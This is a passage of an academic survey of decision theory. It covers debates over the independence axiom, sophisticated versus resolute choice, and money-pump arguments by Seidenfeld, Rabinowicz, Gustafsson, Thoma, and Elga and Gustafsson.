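The stability of preferences became the main issue when Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz returned to the proof in three short notes, printed one after another in *Theory and Decision*. Seidenfeld complained that Rabinowicz had not given enough weight to the proof's restriction to agents with stable preferences. If the agent in the counterexample has unstable preferences, the counterexample does not count against the proof.

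Seidenfeld (2000), in *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility*, used tie-breaking rules to show the instability. If you take tea when you could have had coffee, nobody can tell whether you prefer tea or are indifferent. Seidenfeld holds that we need tie-breaking rules to reveal indifference even in a single choice. He then considers an agent who is indifferent between lotteries a and b but strictly prefers a fifty-fifty gamble between b and a third lottery f to the same gamble with a in place of b. He argues that if this agent uses backward induction, its preference between a and b must change at certain choice nodes.

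The tree with the lottery plan and the cash plan suggests why. At the later node, an agent that is really indifferent should have no objection to a rule such as "in a tie, take the cash". But if it expects to follow that rule, going up offers only an 11% chance of $650,000. At the start, it wants its later self to take Y. But an agent that reliably takes Y at the later node behaves there much like one that prefers Y.

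But it doesn't behave exactly like one. Suppose we offer $650,001 instead of $650,000. An agent that had come to prefer Y would still take Y, if the preference was worth more than a dollar to it. An agent that kept to its plan only because nothing better was available would now take the cash. So an agent can let its plan break a tie and remain indifferent, at least if we measure indifference by whether a small bonus would change its choice.

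Rabinowicz (2000), in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, replied by clarifying what it means for preferences to be stable. A good deal depends on this, because there is more than one comparison that might stay the same over time. In his further reply, Seidenfeld (2000), in *The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts*, separated them. In terms of our tree, the agent can compare Y with $650,000 in several ways:

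- as *constant acts*, where it gets one or the other for certain;
- as *called-off acts*, where it gets one or the other if the event occurs, and the deal is off otherwise;
- as *hypothetical acts*, where it supposes that the event has occurred and asks which it would rather have.

Independence links the agent's present preferences between called-off acts to those between constant acts. If the agent doesn't care about the chance event for its own sake, its preferences between constant acts also match its preferences between hypothetical acts. Stability over time links its present preferences between hypothetical acts to the preferences it will have between constant acts once the event has occurred.

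The agent in the counterexample violates only independence. It is indifferent between Y and the cash now, on the supposition that the event occurs, and after the event occurs, but it prefers the called-off act with Y to the one with the cash. In this sense its preferences are stable. We could call them unstable by requiring its later preference between Y and the cash to match its present preference between the called-off acts, but that would build independence into the definition of stability.

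Seidenfeld therefore argues differently in his further reply. He assumes stability, supposes that the agent's present preferences violate independence, and constructs two called-off acts that are both admissible in the same sequential decision even though the agent strictly prefers one of them. This is inconsistent if "admissible" means the same thing throughout, because an agent with a preference ordering should not treat an option as admissible when it has a better one.

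Our tree can be read this way too. The agent may go up, and if the event occurs, it may take the cash, because it is indifferent between the cash and Y. It has then carried out the cash plan without making a forbidden move, even though it strictly preferred the lottery plan from the start.

A defender of the sophisticated chooser can reply that a series of permitted moves need not form a permitted plan. The agent is not permitted to adopt the cash plan at the start, because the lottery plan is better and feasible. Once it has adopted the lottery plan, it will take Y. This reply works if plans break ties; otherwise, the agent cannot ensure that it gets the plan it prefers.

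### Steele's assessment

Steele reexamined the debate in 2010, in a paper that also criticizes Hammond's case for the expected utility axioms and replaces it with an argument from sure losses. She concluded that Seidenfeld's critics had mistaken the crux of his argument, which is how to model an agent's future choices when the agent is indifferent between branches. She thinks this reading makes the argument much more persuasive than they had supposed, though she also considers how one might resist its conclusion.

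Exact ties matter so much because the sophisticated chooser's prospects can worsen abruptly around them, as in Rabinowicz's original tree. If the cash on offer is $649,999, the sophisticated chooser will take Y at the later node, so going up is worth a 10% chance of $5 million. If the cash is $650,001, it will take the cash, and going up is worth an 11% chance of $650,001. Adding two dollars to one option leaves the agent with a prospect it likes far less. An agent who obeys independence never faces such a drop, because near the tie the two prospects have almost the same value. The sophisticated chooser cannot avoid the drop, and a rule about ties only determines whether the tie falls before or after it.

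This helps Seidenfeld, since the drop occurs under every treatment of ties. But it doesn't prove his case, because the sophisticated chooser already accepts that improving one of its later options can leave it worse off. He needed a contradiction in the agent's own principles, and he gets one only by ruling out an agent that chooses between equally good options by following the plan it has adopted.

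I see no strong reason to rule that agent out. It does let its past affect its choices, which is a small step toward McClennen's view, and he could ask why a plan should matter only at a tie. The sophisticated chooser can answer that following a plan at a tie never requires acting against its current preference.

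## Resolute choice and money pumps from 2002 to 2026

The debate about Seidenfeld's proof concerned exact ties. In a paper he wrote in 2002, he found an objection to dropping independence that does not depend on ties. *A contrast between two decision rules for use with (convex) sets* (Seidenfeld 2004) compares Levi's E-admissibility with Γ-maximin, which ranks options by their lowest expected value. Γ-maximin keeps ordering but violates independence.

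### Paying to avoid free information

Suppose an agent thinks the probability of some event lies between 0.25 and 0.75. One bet pays 1 if the event occurs, and the opposite bet pays 1 if it does not. The lowest expected value of each bet is 0.25. But if a fair coin decides which bet the agent gets, the agent has a 50% chance of winning whatever the probability of the event. The mixture therefore has an expected value of 0.5.

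The agent can buy the mixture for 0.40, which leaves it 0.10 ahead. Or it can look at the coin first, and then either pay 0.35 for the bet that the coin selected or take a payment of 0.05. After it looks, the selected bet is worth only 0.25 by its rule. Buying that bet would leave it 0.10 behind, so it takes the 0.05. The agent foresees that it will do this whether the coin lands heads or tails, so looking is worth 0.05. It therefore buys the mixture without looking.

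The Γ-maximin agent pays 0.05 to avoid free information, because an agent that looked at it and then bought would have got the same bet for 0.05 less.

Seidenfeld notes that Γ-maximin is nevertheless immune to an ordinary Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money in every case. If the agent accepts only bets whose lowest expected value is at least zero, the bets together also have an expected value of at least zero at every probability in its range, so they cannot lose money in every case. The rule causes trouble only when the agent chooses in steps.

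Levi's agent accepts the offer to look, because the plan of looking and then buying is worth 0.15 at every probability in the range. This is slightly generous to Levi, because it assumes that the agent will buy after looking, which E-admissibility doesn't require. Suppose heads selects the bet on the event and tails selects the opposite bet. The agent may refuse the first bet because the event's probability might be below 0.40, and the second because it might be above 0.60. An agent disposed to refuse in both cases is following a plan worth only 0.05 at every probability.

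A resolute chooser with Γ-maximin preferences also looks at the coin and then buys for 0.35 whichever way it lands. McClennen could therefore keep the preferences and blame sophisticated choice for the refusal to look, if resolute choice is defensible.

### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory by describing money pumps for agents who violate it. His basic pump against violations of independence has the form of the tree with the binding fee. Another pump applies to Allais's original preferences and works even if the agent has no preference between X and Y by themselves.

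In a version with round numbers, the agent holds a ticket whose prize depends on a coin toss. After the toss, it can pay $20 to swap the ticket.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ticket | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million |
| Swap for $20 | 10% chance of $5 million | $1 million for certain |

An agent with Allais preferences will swap in both cases, if $20 is a small enough cost. But before the toss, keeping and swapping offer the same overall chances (5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing), except that swapping costs $20. The agent foresees that it will swap, so it will pay $10 before the toss to cancel the later offers. It could have kept its ticket for free by turning down every offer. Gustafsson (2020) had already used a related argument against the same preferences in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the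 Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*.

Both pumps work on sophisticated choosers. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, recommends dropping independence and choosing resolutely. It originally described sophisticated choosers, like resolute ones, as immune to money pumps. Its author added a correction after Elliott Thornley pointed out that sophisticated choosers can end up paying for what they could have kept for free.

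A resolute chooser facing a money pump plans to turn down every offer and does so. Gustafsson finds six accounts of this resolve in the literature and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments.

One answer is that the agent acts against its preference at the time. Gustafsson calls this irrational, since an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about. A defender might say that following the plan is still better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson replies that this comparison no longer matters at the later node, where the agent prefers to deviate from the plan.

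McClennen's early work suggests that the agent revises its preferences to fit the plan. Gustafsson agrees that this agent escapes the money pump, but thinks that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments", because an agent that has to give up its preferences to avoid a loss has not defended them. He also argues that revising preferences is an extra option, which the decision tree ought to show. If that option has a high enough cost, the agent won't take it and will be back in the original pump.

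He makes the same point about a third answer, that an agent with a plan becomes unable to depart from it. This answer also seems false, since people can break their plans. In 2011 the economists John Hey and Luca Panaccione reported an experiment on dynamic choice in which they classed most subjects as resolute. Their result concerns how people behave, so it gives McClennen some evidence that resolve is realistic but none that it is rational.

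McClennen later explained resolve in other ways. In 1997 he appealed to a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that such a preference is one of the agent's overall preferences, which the axioms govern. By 2009 McClennen was describing outcomes in enough detail to include whether the agent had kept to its plan. On this account the agent prefers "Y, having kept to my plan" to "X, having broken it", even though it prefers X to Y. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about keeping to a plan for its own sake, because the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply and the options the agent gave up are a sunk cost.

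The last answer is the tie-breaking policy Rabinowicz described, under which the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This policy does not help here because the agent prefers to deviate.

The objection to revised preferences is weaker than it looks, because a resolute agent does not replace its Allais preferences with ones that satisfy independence. It would still choose X over Y if offered them outside any plan, and it still ranks the Y plan above the X plan. It prefers Y to X only at a node its plan leads through. Gustafsson can answer that the agent must then be treating X differently because of the plan, which is the preference he has already called irrational. But he would then be relying on a judgment about what an agent may care about, and someone who rejects separability need not share it.

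McClennen has a better reply, which is to deny that an agent must always act on its preferences between lotteries.

### What counts as the agent's ends

Johanna Thoma develops the ideas needed for this reply in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*. Suppose the Cookie Monster wants only cookies, and can either have 40 for certain or toss a coin for 100. Either choice seems a sensible way to pursue cookies. His desire for cookies doesn't determine how much risk he should take to get them, and Thoma thinks that, within limits, rationality doesn't either.

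If the agent in the tree with the binding fee cares only about money in this way, it may take Y at the second node even though it is inclined towards X. Y is a reasonable gamble for someone who wants money, and keeping to the plan saves the $10 fee. The agent therefore has a reason to act against its preference between the lotteries, and none of its ends gives it a reason not to.

This answers Gustafsson, who treats preferences between lotteries as part of what the agent cares about. But it makes resolute choice only one permissible policy among several, which is less than McClennen wanted. Thoma also allows the agent to decline to pay the fee and then take X, which avoids the loss too. The agent's initial preference for the Y plan no longer obliges it to carry out that plan.

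Thoma's main target is Hammond, who uses "consequentialism" to mean, roughly, that the structure of a decision tree should make no difference to what the agent does. McClennen calls this condition normal-form coincidence. Hammond combines it with sophisticated choice and some technical assumptions to conclude that the agent must maximize expected utility.

Thoma asks what an agent's ends would have to be for both requirements to make sense. Suppose its end at each node is to get the lottery it likes best among those still open. Then it should choose in a sophisticated way and take X at the second node. It has no reason at that node to mind that the whole course of action now amounts to an 11% chance of $1 million, a lottery it did not want at the start. That lottery, with its 89% risk of nothing, is no longer among its options.

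Suppose instead that the agent's end is to do well by its preferences among the lotteries open at the start, including risks that have already passed. Hammond's consequentialism then makes sense, but the agent should take Y, so it should not be sophisticated. An agent with both sorts of ends is in conflict and may have to compromise. Thoma does not think this conflict requires the agent to change its preferences to satisfy independence.

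Counting lotteries as ends at all raises a further problem. Someone with a strong enough desire for certainty could prefer a sure outcome to a gamble that turns out better in every case. If that desire is one of the person's ends, the preference isn't instrumentally irrational, and even dominance fails as a general requirement. Thoma therefore advises defenders of expected utility theory to count only outcomes as ends. Like Steele, she also thinks they do better to argue from sure losses than from Hammond's consequentialism.

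The same split appears in the 1988 dispute. Seidenfeld excuses the sophisticated chooser on the ground that the better plan is not available to it. This excuse works only if lotteries are among the chooser's ends, because only then must it act on its preference between X and Y. McClennen's response fits the view that only outcomes are among its ends. The argument from decision trees does not establish independence on either view.

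Thoma's position makes it hard to say where the agent who pays went wrong. Gustafsson holds that if an agent with rational preferences makes an irrational series of choices, at least one of those choices must be irrational. In this tree the agent makes only one choice, to pay $10. It correctly predicted that it would otherwise take X, and it reasonably preferred Y minus $10 to X. Thoma has to fault the agent for being disposed to take X later, even though taking X would have been permissible.

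### A money pump for incomplete preferences

Seidenfeld's own solution was to follow Levi and give up ordering. Gustafsson also has a money pump against agents who do this. It applies to those who violate completeness, the part of ordering that requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them.

Take Levi's agent with the red and black tickets, which pay $100 each and where the probability of red lies between 0.3 and 0.7. It prefers neither ticket. It is not indifferent either, because taking a dollar or two off one ticket doesn't make it prefer the other. The agent starts with the red ticket and knows that it will receive these offers in order, until it accepts one:

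| Offer | If it accepts | If it declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red ticket, less $1 | Goes to offer 2 |
| 2 | Red ticket, less $2 | Goes to offer 3 |
| 3 | Black ticket | Goes to offer 4 |
| 4 | Black ticket, less $1 | Keeps the red ticket |

At offer 4 the agent prefers neither option, so it might take either. If it declines offer 3, it could therefore end up with the black ticket less $1, and it could not end up with anything it prefers to the black ticket. So a cautious agent accepts offer 3. Offer 2 is then a choice between the red ticket less $2 and the black ticket, and again the agent might take either. If it declines offer 1, it could therefore end up with the red ticket less $2, and it could not end up with anything it prefers to the red ticket less $1. So it accepts offer 1 and pays a dollar for a ticket it could have kept.

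The pump needs two assumptions about choices between incomparable options. The first is that choosing either option is not irrational, whatever the agent planned earlier. The second is that an agent must not risk a worse result when it has no prospect of one it prefers. Levi's rule for single choices does not include the second assumption. Gustafsson argues for it separately and applies it even to an agent that is certain it would choose well later.

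That is difficult to accept. An agent with a reliable tie-breaking rule, of the kind Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz discussed in 2000, might know that it will keep the red ticket at offer 4, in which case it runs no risk by declining the first three offers. Gustafsson replies that his argument makes no assumptions about what the agent believes. The argument does assume separability, and he acknowledges that it would fail if breaking the rule at offer 4 were irrational. He sees no reason why breaking the rule should be irrational, since the agent did not prefer the red ticket to the black ticket less $1 when it made its plan.

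But Levi's agent can keep to a plan here without choosing anything it likes less than the alternative. It can do the same in Seidenfeld's coin example, by looking and then buying. If it may rely on its confidence that it will keep to the plan, it escapes the pump with much less resolve than McClennen's agent needs.

### Ambiguity and complete preferences

The money pump for incomplete preferences does not apply to Γ-maximin, which ranks all options. A January 2026 proof by Elga and Gustafsson does cover Γ-maximin agents. It applies to any agent who has complete and transitive preferences and is ambiguity-sensitive, meaning that the agent cares whether the odds of a bet are known or unknown.

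Someone draws a ball from each of two urns. Half the balls in one urn are red, and nobody knows the proportion in the other. Let H be the proposition that the ball from the known urn is red, and U that the ball from the unknown urn is red. An ambiguity-averse agent would rather bet on H than on U, and also rather bet against H than against U. In the proof, the agent learns whether the balls match, meaning that H and U are both true or both false.

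1. If the balls match, a bet on H pays exactly when a bet on U does. The agent will then be indifferent between these two bets, and likewise between the bets against H and against U.
2. If the balls don't match, a bet on H pays exactly when a bet against U does, and a bet on U pays exactly when a bet against H does.
3. Suppose that on learning of a mismatch the agent would prefer betting against H to betting against U. By step 2, it would then prefer betting on U to betting on H. So its initial preference for betting on H disappears whatever it learns.
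4. Suppose instead that on learning of a mismatch it would find betting against U at least as good as betting against H. Then its initial preference for betting against H disappears whatever it learns.

Because the agent's preferences are complete, one of these suppositions must hold. Either way, there are two bets, P and Q, such that the agent prefers P now but knows it will find Q at least as good once it learns whether the balls match.

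This becomes a money pump if the agent starts with P less $1. It can pay another dollar to keep its bet and receive no further offers. If it refuses, it learns whether the balls match and can then swap its bet for Q. It would swap, because by then it finds Q at least as good as P, and so better than P less $1. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to choosing Q. If the fees are small enough, the agent prefers P less $2 to Q, so it pays. It could have had P less $1 by refusing both offers.

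Suppose an agent uses Γ-maximin, the bets pay $100, and the probability of U lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The agent values a bet on H at $50 and a bet on U at $25. Suppose also that it updates every probability in its range when it learns whether the balls match. If they match, H becomes exactly as uncertain as U, and the value of the bet on H drops to $25. If they don't match, H becomes as uncertain as the falsity of U, and the value also drops to $25. The agent is paying to avoid learning whether the balls match because either answer would lower its valuation of the bet on H.

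Seidenfeld's 1988 result needed lotteries with given chances, stochastic dominance, an Archimedean condition and a strong form of backward induction. Elga and Gustafsson's proof needs none of these, but it does assume that the agent can always make an option slightly worse by attaching a small penalty. It also applies to a narrower class of agents. It assumes complete preferences, which excludes Levi's agents, and it may not cover agents with Allais preferences who know all the odds, because they need not be ambiguity-sensitive.

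A resolute chooser refuses to pay and then refuses to swap, so it keeps P less $1. Which assumption it rejects depends on how its resolve works. If it acts on an inner commitment, it can accept that it will prefer Q after learning whether the balls match, but it denies that it must choose what it then prefers. If its preferences adapt to its plan, it rejects what Elga and Gustafsson call Learning Elimination, the assumption that an agent's preferences after learning something depend only on what its options yield in the cases still possible. They leave the case against resolute choice to Gustafsson's book and earlier critics.
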